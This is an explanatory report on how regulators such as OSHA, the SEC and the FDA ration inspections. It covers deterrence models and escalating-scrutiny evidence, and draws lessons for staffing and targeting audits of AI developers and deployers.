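# Regulator capacity, inspection targeting and selective enforcement: what AI oversight would need

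## What inspections are for, and why regulators must ration them

A regulatory inspection is an official check on whether a firm obeys the rules. An inspector may walk a factory floor, read account books, test a product or question staff, and the regulator may then order repairs, impose a fine or take the firm to court. Governments rely on inspections where outsiders cannot easily see a violation, such as a missing guard on a machine, client money that is not in the accounts listed on the statements, or a dirty filling line in a drug plant. Most regulators lack the staff to visit every firm often, so they have to choose which firms to visit, how often and how closely to inspect them. The public bodies now starting to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice, with little experience of making it.

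Workplace safety regulators in the United States have too few inspectors to visit every workplace regularly. The AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of labor unions, counted 1,651 government inspectors for about 12 million workplaces, or roughly one for every 7,300, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. Of these inspectors, 618 work for the federal government and the rest for states that run their own programs. The federation calculates that the federal inspectors could reach each workplace once every 191 years. Official figures are similar, which matters because a union federation has an interest in a stark number. SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges* reproduces a Labor Department passage that gives 11.6 million worksites and an expected 1,720 federal and state inspectors in 2026.

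The 191 years are an average, and the chance of inspection varies between workplaces. A roofing contractor can expect an inspector soon after a worker dies in a fall. A small accounting office will probably never be inspected, and Congress restricts enforcement at small employers in low-hazard industries.

### Three agencies that inspect

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety and health standards in most private workplaces. Its maximum penalty for 2026 is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, plus up to $16,550 for each day that an employer leaves a hazard uncorrected past the deadline (OSHA, 2026). Employers usually pay far less. A firm with 25 or fewer employees can have its penalty reduced by 70 percent for its size alone, and the average federal penalty for a serious violation in fiscal year 2025 was $4,678, according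 to the AFL-CIO.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the US securities markets, and its Division of Examinations inspects, or "examines", the firms in them. The SEC oversees more than 30,000 entities, including 15,900 investment advisers and 3,200 broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or on their own account), according to *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The division had 1,079 staff in October 2024 and lost 150 of them over the following year. According to the SEC, examiners check whether a firm follows securities law, keeps to what it has told its customers and has reasonable systems for supervising its staff. Examiners do not impose fines. When they find problems, they typically send the firm a "deficiency letter" listing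 them or, for what an older SEC page calls "more egregious violations", refer the matter to the separate Division of Enforcement, which investigates and recommends legal action.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the plants that make medicines for the US market, many of them abroad. Mondaq's *GAO Report Recommends Retaining FDA's Drug Inspectional Workforce* reports that the agency has had between 200 and 250 investigators since the pandemic, for more than 4,700 registered plants. Investigators visit before the agency approves a drug, when they have cause for suspicion, and routinely. The FDA can send a public warning letter, withhold approval of drugs from a plant, stop its products at the border or ask a court to seize them. It also avoids some visits by relying on inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

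The staffing ratios differ widely: about 7,300 workplaces for each safety inspector, 28 registered entities for each member of the SEC's examination staff, and 20 plants for each FDA investigator. Yet all three agencies ration inspections, largely because of how long each one takes. OSHA carried out 30,273 federal inspections in fiscal year 2025, or about 49 per federal inspector by the union's count. The SEC staff who examine investment advisers and funds each completed fewer than six in fiscal year 2021, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Registered Investment Adviser Examinations* (2022), and even that was almost double the figure six years earlier. A regulator with only a few dozen firms to watch can still be badly short of people if a competent inspection of one firm takes a team several months.

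### How likely a violator is to get caught

*Inspection probability* is the chance that the regulator inspects a given firm in a given period. One visit every 191 years is a probability of about half of one percent a year. The probability is much higher for investment advisers. The SEC examined 16 percent of them in fiscal year 2021.

*Detection probability* is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. It depends on the inspector's expertise, access to the right records and places, and time. A violator's chance of being caught by inspection is the probability of a visit multiplied by the detection probability. If examiners visit 16 percent of advisers in a year and would spot a particular fraud in half of their visits (the half is an assumption, for illustration), the fraudulent adviser has an 8 percent chance of being caught that year. Agencies routinely publish the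 share of firms they visit, but detection probability is much harder to know because nobody has a list of the violations that inspectors missed.

With a fixed staff, a regulator can raise one of these probabilities only by lowering the other, and it is tempted to raise the one that appears in its annual report. The SEC's public goals for its broker-dealer program include the percentage of firms examined during the year. In a survey of the managers and staff involved, about 45 percent agreed that the drive to meet numerical targets hurt the quality or scope of examinations, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced Planning, Performance Measurement and Evaluation, and Information Can Improve Oversight* (2024). The evaluation also found that examiners often limited the scope of examinations and often waived asset verification, the step in which they confirm that client assets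 exist. The inspector general acknowledged that a narrow examination may be sensible for a particular firm, but the SEC's examinations division did not track its use of limited scopes and waivers, so it could not tell whether its examinations were covering the riskiest firms. Examiners may also conduct an entire examination by letter and telephone, as they did early in the pandemic.

### What an inspection changes

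Some of the benefit of an inspection is immediate, as when an inspector finds an unguarded saw and the employer has to guard it. Regulators also hope to change how firms behave when no inspector is present. *Specific deterrence* is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that receives it, for instance when an employer pays a fine and then keeps the guards on. *General deterrence* is the effect on firms that the regulator did not inspect, for instance when a competitor hears about the fine and checks its own saws.

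A small inspectorate depends heavily on general deterrence, because its inspections directly affect only the few workplaces it visits. Its penalties may be too small to deter the rest. A fine of $4,678 once every 191 years averages about $24 a year. That figure understates what a dangerous employer risks, because accidents and complaints bring inspectors sooner, and a citation can also damage a firm's reputation and require it to pay for repairs. Even so, the sum is small compared with the cost of a safety program.

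Inspections also inform the regulator. The SEC's examination division lists four purposes for its work. Even a visit to a firm with nothing wrong would serve two of them, monitoring risk and informing policy.

### Choosing whom to inspect

A *programmed inspection* is one that the regulator plans under a selection rule, while an unprogrammed one follows an event such as an accident or a complaint. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* requires "objective or neutral selection criteria" for programmed inspections and ranks them last in priority, behind imminent dangers, deaths and catastrophes, and complaints and referrals. Managers may depart from that order, and programmed inspections made up 13,962 of the 30,273 federal inspections (46%) in fiscal year 2025. The mix matters for deterrence because an employer can lower its chance of an unprogrammed inspection by preventing accidents or by discouraging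 workers from complaining. Neither prevents a programmed inspection if the regulator selects workplaces on other grounds.

*Risk-based targeting* means choosing whom to inspect by an estimate of likely harm or likely violation. The two estimates can point to different firms. A well-run chemical plant is unlikely to break the rules but could kill hundreds of people if it did, while a careless small workshop may break several rules every day and endanger three people. Regulators may also inspect a firm because they know little about it. The SEC Division of Examinations' *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for advisers that the agency has never examined or that registered only recently. Some selection rules do not depend on risk. For example, OSHA's national office sends its field offices a randomly selected list of active construction projects.

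Any such choice leads to *selective enforcement*, a term with two meanings that are often confused. In the neutral sense, a regulator pursues some violators and not others, which no agency with limited staff can avoid. In the accusatory sense, it chooses on illegitimate grounds, such as the owner's religion or the firm's public criticism of the government. The two can look identical from outside, since in both cases one firm is penalized and a neighbor with the same fault is not. Written criteria help distinguish them because officials must then be able to explain why they chose a particular firm. OSHA's field staff, for example, must record in the case file any departure from the normal order of priorities. An SEC examiner who finds a breach during an inspection must still decide between a letter and a referral, and that decision can be as selective as the choice of which firm to inspect.

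### What an AI audit can consist of

An *AI audit* is an outside examination of a developer's models, documents or safety practices against a stated requirement. Without a stated requirement, a tester can report what a model does but cannot conclude that its developer has broken a rule.

The cheapest form of inspection is document review, in which the auditor compares the developer's safety policy, pre-release test records and incident logs with what the rule requires. Like an SEC examination by correspondence, this covers only what the firm wrote down and handed over. In model testing, the auditor gives the model tasks and studies the results, for example to find out whether it will help a user build a weapon. How much the tester can learn depends on access. Someone using the public product can test the model only with all its filters in place, but a developer can also provide access to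 a version without them, or to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. The tester also needs some assurance that the model being tested is the one that customers, or the developer's own engineers, use.

Interviews can reveal what documents and tests do not, such as engineers skipping a written review procedure when a release is late. Site access, which may mean access to computer systems as well as buildings, lets auditors read original logs instead of extracts, see who can copy the weights, and find out which unreleased models the company runs internally. Each added form of access makes violations more likely to be detected, but it also takes up the time of people who understand the technology well enough to interpret what they find, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

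A government body can do this work itself or leave part of it to a *third-party auditor*, a private body that checks compliance instead of or alongside government inspectors. US finance has long had a similar arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a not-for-profit body that Congress authorized to oversee broker-dealers, examines each of them at least once every four years. The SEC also conducts its own examinations and oversees the Authority. Investment advisers have no equivalent of the Authority, and the SEC is often their only regulator.

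### A handful of developers, many thousands of deployers

An AI regulator may have to oversee two very different groups. The first is the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. The EU's AI Act classes their products as *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and it attaches extra duties to the most capable of these, which it treats as posing systemic risk. The *AI Office*, a part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Its powers include the *request for information*, a formal demand for documents or answers under Article 91 of the Act. The second group is the many thousands of firms that use AI in their own business, such as employers who screen job applicants with it, banks that use it to decide on loans, and hospitals that use it to read scans.

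A regulator with only five frontier developers to oversee could inspect all of them every year. The difficulty would be inspecting deeply enough to find a violation in a large, secretive organization whose technology changes from month to month. General deterrence would matter little, because there would be no uninspected firms to deter. Suspicions of unfairness would also be harder to settle. An agency accused of singling out one employer among thousands can compare its treatment of that employer with its treatment of hundreds of similar ones, but five developers are too few for such a comparison.

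Deployers, like the workplaces OSHA oversees, are too numerous for a regulator to inspect more than a small share of them. Many of their likely violations are easy to find on inspection, such as a missing notice to job applicants or a human reviewer who exists only on paper. But few deployers will be inspected, so the regulator has to choose its targets well and hope that news of its penalties spreads. A team of specialists large enough to examine five developers in depth could inspect only a tiny fraction of fifty thousand deployers, and generalists with checklists would lack the expertise to examine a frontier laboratory.

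### Kinds of evidence

Research on these questions comes in several forms, which are not interchangeable. Economists and political scientists build formal models that assume a firm weighs the cost of compliance against the risk of a penalty, then derive how often a regulator must inspect. The derivation is exact, but the models don't test whether managers actually reason that way or have any idea of the odds.

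Agency records give the actual numbers of staff, visits and fines, but they include violations only where inspectors looked. A rise in recorded violations may therefore mean that firms got worse, that inspectors got better or that the agency changed how it picks targets. Field experiments avoid this problem. If a lottery decides which firms are inspected, any later difference between the two groups is, chance aside, the effect of the inspection. But regulators seldom agree to a lottery, and a result from one industry may not carry over to another. Researchers therefore also look for natural experiments, in which an accident of timing, a budget cut or a change in publicity affected some firms but not other, similar ones. They must then argue that the two groups did not differ in any other way that could explain the result.

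Researchers can simulate a different selection rule by using past inspections to calculate how many violations or injuries it would have caught. This is an inexpensive way to compare rules before anyone adopts them, but it doesn't account for how firms would react to the new rule.

Inquiries into failures give the most detail about a single case, including who visited, what they saw and why nobody acted. Investigators open them because something went wrong, so they don't show how often inspections fail. Inspection files have limits too. The SEC's inspector general reviewed 121 broker-dealer examinations and concluded that staff had generally followed procedure, but that doesn't show how many violations the examiners missed. Court rulings establish what a regulator may lawfully do and what a firm must prove to show that officials singled it out, but they cover only disputes that somebody had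 the money and motive to litigate.

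## Formal models: how much inspection deterrence requires

In the simplest models of law enforcement, a firm breaks a rule if doing so would save it more than the fine it can expect to pay. Jeremy Bentham reasoned this way in the eighteenth century. Becker (1974) gave the modern version in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. In Becker's account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

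Applied to inspections, the condition has four terms. Let p be the inspection probability, d the detection probability, F the penalty and B the saving from violating, with p and B measured over the same period. The firm complies when

p × d × F ≥ B

The left side is the expected fine. At OSHA's average penalty and inspection rate, it is only about $24 a year, so by this calculation a firm would save money if it ignored any rule that costs more than that to follow.

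A fine that only takes back the saving (F = B) deters nobody unless the regulator is certain to catch the violation. If it catches one violator in ten, the fine has to be ten times the saving. The firm also acts on its own estimates of p and d, which may be far from the true values, so more frequent inspections add no deterrence if firms don't notice them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has a turnover of €10 billion and is subject to a law that caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, much as the EU's AI Act does for providers of general-purpose AI models. The largest possible fine is therefore €300 million. If the firm would save €100 million a year by skipping the work the law requires, deterrence requires p × d to be at least one third.

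If an inspection has a 30 percent chance of finding the violation, the expected fine is only €90 million even when the regulator inspects every year, and the firm violates. A second inspection in the same year raises the chance of detection to 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) and the expected fine to €153 million, which is enough to deter the firm. If the firm stood to save €200 million, deterrence would take four such inspections a year, and if it stood to save more than €300 million, no number would be enough.

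The calculation assumes that the two inspections are independent. If both teams work from the same documents supplied by the firm, the second team will tend to miss what the first missed, and in the extreme case detection stays at 0.3. A single inspection that caught slightly more than a third of violations would have been enough, so a modest improvement in inspection quality can replace a second visit.

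Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that false accusations also weaken deterrence, because a firm that may be fined even when it obeys gains less by obeying. If e is the chance that an inspection wrongly finds a compliant firm in violation, the condition becomes p × (d − e) × F ≥ B. Suppose each of the two inspections has a 10 percent chance of such an error. A compliant firm then has a 19 percent chance of being wrongly accused at least once, so d − e is 0.51 − 0.19 = 0.32 and the deterrent effect is €96 million. This is less than B, so two inspections are no longer enough to deter the violation.

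Firms can also lower d themselves. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of the economic literature, describes companies that invest in "uninspectability", for example by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector who samples at random is less likely to hit the illegal outlet. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections or higher fines encourage this spending and can leave the environment worse off. More thorough inspections discourage it because they make hiding less effective. Where firms have much scope to hide things, this is a reason to prefer fewer, deeper inspections to many shallow ones.

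### Rare inspections and very large fines

Inspectors cost money and fines bring it in, so the condition seems to let a regulator save money by inspecting less and fining more. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions* (Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci, 2021) gives the example of a property developer tempted by a doubtful tax position. The government can raise the penalty or the audit rate, and in Becker's model only the product of the two matters to the developer. By the same logic, inspecting 50% of firms each year with a fine of €200 million has the same deterrent effect as inspecting 5% with a fine of €2 billion, and the second policy needs a tenth of the inspectors.

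Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and raising the punishment to compensate. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best fine takes everything the offender owns. If the fine is any smaller, the government can raise it and spend less on detection, keeping the product of fine and probability constant. Nobody behaves differently, and the government saves money.

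No regulator operates this way, but Polinsky and Shavell think governments could double fines in areas where they are very low and cut enforcement spending without losing deterrence. Their example is corporate health and safety violations, for which they consider fines "frequently minuscule in relation to corporate assets". They also cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 percent of the harm caused, although the estimate left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

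The most obvious obstacle is that legislatures cap fines and voters dislike ruinous ones. Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when governments combine rare capture with harsh punishment, so a higher F can lower the chance that anyone pays it. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. Heyes reports evidence that large US corporations have moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so fines and lawsuits reach only the subsidiary. A larger fine also gives a company more reason to hire lawyers. In one model in the survey, raising the fine for illegal dumping could increase dumping because firms spend more on contesting the case.

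Attitudes to risk complicate the trade-off between p and F. According to Becker, people with judicial experience generally believe that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment. In the model this holds only for offenders who like taking risks, for whom a rare, very large penalty is a poor substitute for a likely one. For people who dislike risk, very large fines deter well but impose a heavy burden, which is harder to justify when inspectors' mistakes lead to innocent people being fined.

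Setting every fine at the maximum also removes marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a smaller offense over a larger one. If the fine for a small leak takes everything a company has, the company has no financial reason to prevent a large one. Most inspections make this problem easier to handle because one visit can uncover both minor and serious violations. Polinsky and Shavell show that the regulator then must inspect often enough to deter the worst violations at the maximum fine, and at that rate smaller fines are enough to deter minor ones.

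Some offenders can cause more harm than they could ever pay for. Polinsky and Shavell derive the ideal fine as the harm divided by the probability that the offender pays. A firm with assets of €10 billion that could cause €50 billion of damage, and that would escape half the time, should therefore face a fine of €100 billion, which it could not pay. Their remedy is to punish the dangerous act before the harm occurs. In their example, a chemical tank has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A fine for the rupture has to be $10 million, but a fine for using the substandard tank need only be $1 million, which the owner may be able to pay. That figure assumes that inspectors always find the tank. If they find only one such tank in ten, the fine has to be $10 million again, so punishing dangerous acts only helps when detection is good. Polinsky and Shavell recommend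 imprisonment only after fines have reached their limit, because prisons are expensive.

### Harrington's two groups

With a capped fine and few inspectors, spreading inspections evenly can fail to deter any violations. Suppose 100 firms each save 10 by violating, the fine is 15, inspectors never miss a violation, and the regulator can carry out 30 inspections per period. If it spreads them evenly, each firm faces an expected fine of 4.5 and violates. If it instead announces that it will inspect each of 45 firms with a probability of two thirds and ignore the rest, those 45 face an expected fine of 10 and comply, while the other 55 violate.

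In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a subtler form of concentration to explain why US factories seemed to obey pollution rules far more than the condition predicts. Heyes, citing Harrington's paper, reports that Connecticut authorities issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. Those penalties averaged $221, which works out to less than $6 per known violation. Actual compliance may have been lower than it seemed, because regulators often count a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 federal audit which estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

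In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record, and inspects the ordinary group rarely and the watched group often. An ordinary firm caught in a violation moves to the watched group, and a watched firm that passes an inspection may move back. More frequent inspection is therefore part of the punishment for being caught.

Suppose that compliance costs 10 per period and the fine is 15. The inspection probability is 0.1 in the ordinary group and 0.5 in the watched group, one clean inspection is enough for release, and inspectors never miss a violation. The firm has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a cost of 10 next period weighs as much as a cost of 9 now. The table gives the total expected cost of three policies, adding up all future periods with this discount. (A firm could also comply only in the ordinary group, but that is never cheapest.)

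| Firm's policy | Cost if it starts in the ordinary group | Cost if it starts in the watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 100 | 100 |
| Comply only in the watched group | 27 | 40 |
| Never comply | 43 | 75 |

A firm's cheapest policy is to violate in the ordinary group and comply in the watched group. Compliance in the watched group costs 10 and the expected fine is 7.5, so Becker's condition fails. But a compliant firm has a 50 percent chance of moving to the ordinary group, and that move is worth about 13 to it. The chance is worth about 6 after discounting by one period, which exceeds the 2.5 gap between the compliance cost and the expected fine.

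In each period, a tenth of the firms in the ordinary group move to the watched group and half of those in the watched group move back. The group sizes stay constant when five sixths of firms are in the ordinary group, so a typical firm spends a sixth of its time in the watched group and complies only while it is there. The regulator inspects each firm once every six periods on average. If it spread the same inspections evenly across firms, the expected fine would be 2.5 and no firm would comply.

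Compliance a sixth of the time is poor, but the regulator can raise it by releasing firms more slowly. If it releases only one in five of those that pass an inspection, the firm complies half the time, but the regulator must carry out nearly twice as many inspections. If it releases only one in ten, release is too unlikely to justify the cost of complying, and the firm violates in both groups.

The result also depends on how often inspections catch violations. If inspectors miss a violation, a watched firm can pass the inspection and leave the watched group without having complied. With the numbers in the example, the firm keeps complying in the watched group only if each inspection catches a violation at least 71 percent of the time. At the 30 percent detection rate used in the earlier example, it never complies.

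Friesen (2001) points out in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* that the scheme also does not help a regulator that wants every firm to comply all the time. The threat of the watched group does not affect a firm that always complies, so the ordinary group needs the same inspection probability as it would without any groups, two thirds in the example. For a regulator that accepts partial compliance, Friesen proposes reducing inspections by moving firms into the watched group by lottery and never inspecting the ordinary group. In the example, a lottery that moved a tenth of the ordinary firms each period would produce the same compliance with half the inspections. The lottery would also punish firms with no finding against them, and the regulator would learn nothing about most of the industry. Friesen finds that the lottery becomes unworkable when compliance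 is expensive or the compliance target is high.

Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that the result does not necessarily hold when costs differ and the regulator cannot observe them. In the paper's example, firms with compliance costs below 1.5 comply in both groups, and those with costs above about 22 comply in neither. Only firms with costs in between respond to the threat, and a regulator that misjudges costs may set its inspection rates for a type of firm that is rare.

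### Evidence for escalating scrutiny

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model on 114 students at Purdue University, who repeatedly chose whether to comply and were paid according to the results. In the most informative comparison, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. The model predicts that watched players will always comply if a clean inspection gives them a 90 percent chance of release, and never if the chance is 10 percent. The students violated 37 percent of the time when the chance was 90 percent and 49 percent when it was 10 percent, so the prospect of release mattered, but much less than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan conclude that people make errors, and make fewer of them when errors are expensive. Students playing for about $13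 may behave differently from plant managers, though managers also have to estimate odds that the students were told.

The main test on actual plants is *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), which studies air pollution enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states. The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators", and they keep the label until they resolve every outstanding violation. The data cover more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected 8.5 percent of compliant plants, 23 percent of ordinary violators and 40 percent of high priority violators. Average fines per quarter rose even more steeply, from $40 to $610 to $8,050.

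These differences alone do not show that escalation works, since the worst plants would attract more inspections and fines under any system. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control or put up with the scrutiny. They inferred from plants' actual choices how bad each outcome was for a plant. In one version of the model, a quarter as a high priority violator was as bad as a fine of $10,900, on top of the actual fines and inspections. Blundell and colleagues suggest this may be because the status damages a plant's reputation and local relationships.

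They then simulated a system without escalation. If regulators had fined all violators alike and collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would have been 164 percent higher. To hold damage constant, regulators would have had to collect 519 percent more in fines. In the working-paper version, steeper escalation would have had only a small effect.

This is good evidence that escalation saves on fines, but it comes from a simulation and depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, violations occur by chance and the plant decides how soon to pay for a remedy, whereas Harrington's firm violates on purpose. The study therefore supports escalation as a way to get known problems fixed, but it is weaker evidence about firms that hide deliberate violations, because they would appear in the data as compliant.

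*Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers a rival explanation for lenient regulators and fairly obedient firms, in which the regulator tolerates violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose a company has two plants, compliance costs 15 at each, and the maximum fine is 10. Even if punishment were certain at both plants, the company would pay the fines rather than comply. But if the regulator offers to ignore one plant as long as the other complies, the company pays 15 to avoid fines of 20. The same offer reduces compliance by a company whose costs are below 10 at each plant, since certain punishment would have made it comply at both.

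### Inspection games and unpredictable visits

In the models so far, the regulator commits to its inspection probabilities in advance. Game theorists also study regulators that decide each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies, and the inspections waste money. If the regulator therefore stops inspecting, the firm violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. No predictable pattern is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomize. The regulator inspects just often enough to make the firm indifferent between complying and violating, and the firm violates just often enough to make the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

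In the €10 billion example, suppose that the pair of inspections (d = 0.51) costs the regulator €2 million and that it values catching a violation at €50 million. The firm is indifferent between complying and violating when the regulator inspects with a probability of 100/153, or about 65 percent. The regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the firm violates about 8 percent of the time, because 0.08 × 0.51 × €50 million is roughly €2 million. If the maximum fine doubled, the regulator would inspect half as often, so the violation rate would stay at about 8 percent. Cheaper or more accurate inspections would reduce violations.

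A regulator does better if it can commit in advance to an inspection rate. If a statute required it to inspect slightly more than 65 percent of the time, the firm would always comply. Inspections would then find no violations year after year, and the regulator would still have to justify their cost to the legislature.

Even a regulator with a fixed number of visits should keep the dates unpredictable. Suppose compliance costs 10 a year, the fine is 60 and the regulator can visit every fourth year. If the firm knows the date, it complies in that year and violates in the other three. If each year carries an independent one-in-four chance of a visit, the expected fine for violating is 15 every year, so the firm always complies. Surprise matters less when violations leave traces, because an inspector with four years of reliable records can punish violations from all four. The regulator can visit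 high-risk firms more often and still choose the dates at random.

### Escalating sanctions and the top step

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that some firms break rules by calculation, but others want to obey and fail through ignorance or incompetence. A regulator that treats every firm as a cheat may make the willing ones hostile. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator begins with persuasion and, if the firm does not cooperate, moves up through warning letters, civil fines and criminal prosecution to suspending and finally revoking its license. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the bottom, where enforcement is cheap.

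Harrington's regulator is also lenient at first and harsher later, but for a different reason. It holds back punishment to make release from the watched group attractive, while Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator does so because many firms do not need punishing. The two approaches can be hard to tell apart in practice, and outsiders can undermine either. Heyes notes that citizens who sue violators the regulator has deliberately spared may reduce compliance, because their suits remove the reward for good behavior.

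The usual objection is that persuasion works on a calculating firm only if every higher step is believable. Suppose a drug maker knows that the regulator will never close its plant because hospitals depend on the product. The harshest believable sanction is then the fine below closure. If that fine is less than the saving from violating, the firm has no financial reason to respond to a warning letter either. The harshest sanctions tend to be the least believable, since they also hurt workers and customers. According to Blundell and colleagues, for example, the EPA would undermine political support for itself and for the law it enforces if it drove polluting plants out of business over small infractions.

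Escalation also requires repeated contact. A regulator that finds a problem can return soon to check on it, but a firm inspected only once in several decades faces the lowest penalty each time and may never face the next one. Where a first violation could cause a disaster, it is too dangerous for the regulator to begin with a warning and wait for the next offense.

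## Agency records: how OSHA and the SEC choose whom to inspect

At OSHA and the SEC, accidents, complaints and tips take up much of the inspectors' time, and managers can plan only the rest. The formal models, by contrast, treat the inspection probability as a number that the regulator picks. Both agencies publish selection criteria, staff numbers and inspection counts, which give a rough idea of which firms face a real chance of a visit.

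### OSHA's order of priorities

OSHA gives first priority to imminent danger, such as people working in a deep trench with unsupported walls. It then turns to deaths and severe injuries, workers' complaints, referrals from other agencies, and programmed inspections, in that order. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours.

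A high priority rank does not guarantee an OSHA inspection. Federal inspectors went to the workplace in 40 percent of formal complaints, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' summary *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*. OSHA also carries out programmed inspections, which are nearly half of the federal total, without waiting until it has settled every complaint.

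A field office that has to meet a target number of inspections can do so more easily by choosing short ones. An inspector may need weeks at a chemical plant but only an afternoon at a roofing job. In October 2019 OSHA introduced a weighting system that gives field offices more credit for inspections that take longer or address more serious hazards, but the annual totals that outsiders quote still count every inspection equally.

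### The site-specific list

OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) is the directive for the agency's main program of planned inspections at workplaces outside construction. It took effect on May 20, 2025, for two years, and covers workplaces with at least 20 employees. OSHA chooses which of these to inspect using Form 300A, the annual summary of injuries and illnesses that many employers must submit.

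The central measure is the DART rate, which covers cases that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. It is the number of such cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A plant with nine cases in 300,000 hours has a rate of 6.

One list contains workplaces with high rates in 2023. OSHA sets one cut-off for manufacturers and another for other workplaces because average rates differ widely between industries. It does not give either number in the directive. Another list contains workplaces whose rate was at least twice the national private-sector average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023.

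Employers supply the data and can lower their chance of inspection by leaving injuries out. The AFL-CIO's 2026 report describes underreporting as widespread, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. OSHA therefore adds to its inspection list a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check their figures, and a random sample of those that failed to report. Inspectors also compare three years of injury logs with what they see and hear on site.

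Software draws a random batch of 5 to 50 workplaces from the lists, and the field office normally has to open an inspection at every one before it starts on the next batch. The office can visit them in whatever order saves travel. These rules protect employers from a manager with a grudge, and they help OSHA in court if an employer refuses entry and demands a warrant.

An OSHA office removes from its inspection list any workplace that has had a comprehensive inspection in the previous 36 months, unless OSHA has classed the employer as a severe violator. It also removes members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognize employers with good safety systems, and postpones visits to some employers who have asked for a safety consultation. These rules save inspectors from returning to places they already know, but they also make inspections more predictable. An employer that has just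 had a comprehensive inspection can be confident that it won't have another under this program for three years, although an accident or complaint could still lead to one.

The lists also go out of date. In the spring of 2027, OSHA could still be choosing workplaces to inspect based on injuries from more than three years earlier, and a plant may have replaced its machines or managers since then.

OSHA considers its program for targeting inspections with injury data effective. OSHA reports that, compared with other programmed inspections outside construction, inspections under the program's previous version between April 2023 and December 2024 involved fewer wasted trips, found violations at a larger share of workplaces, and found more violations per inspection. But the number of *serious* violations per inspection was about the same. The program's inspections are comprehensive and exclude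 the smallest workplaces, so they would probably find more violations even if the targeting were no better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that injury data lead inspectors to more dangerous workplaces.

The program is also very small, with 652 inspections in those twenty months, or about 390 a year out of roughly 14,000 programmed inspections of all kinds. Most programmed inspections must therefore come from construction lists and from "emphasis programs", which direct inspectors to a hazard such as lead or combustible dust, or to an industry such as logging or scrapyards. Whether a factory with a high injury rate is inspected may depend more on whether its industry has an emphasis program than on the rate.

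### Counting the inspectors

The Labor Department's inspector general counted 846 federal OSHA inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, a 13 percent drop. These counts exclude state inspectors, who make up 1,033 of the 1,651 inspectors in the AFL-CIO's 2026 report.

The remaining gap between 736 federal inspectors and the AFL-CIO's 618 probably reflects further departures, since the AFL-CIO published its report ten months after the inspector general's second count. The counts may also define inspectors differently, for example by including or leaving out trainees and supervisors. The Labor Department's slightly higher total for 2026 is a projection that depends on the agencies filling their vacancies.

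The average workload is 49 inspections per federal inspector if OSHA's staff is counted as 618, but 41 if it is counted as 736. The lower average is probably more accurate, because the fiscal year ended in September 2025 and OSHA had more than 618 inspectors for much of it. If the 618 carry out 41 inspections each, the annual total will fall to about 25,000.

### What the 191 years measure

The AFL-CIO appears to have calculated its figure of one visit every 191 years by dividing the number of workplaces by the number of annual inspections. Multiplying 191 by the 30,273 federal inspections in fiscal year 2025 gives about 5.8 million workplaces. That is roughly half the national total, which is consistent with leaving out the states that have their own programs. If inspections fell to 25,000 a year, the figure would rise to about 230 years.

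The federation has published the measure for decades, and according to ASSP it rose from 84 years in the first report to 186 years in 2023. Much of the increase comes from economic growth. OSHA now covers 85 percent more establishments than it did 35 years ago, according to the 2026 report as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. If the number of inspections had stayed the same, that growth alone would have raised the interval from 84 to about 155 years. The rest of the increase implies that OSHA now carries out about a sixth fewer inspections.

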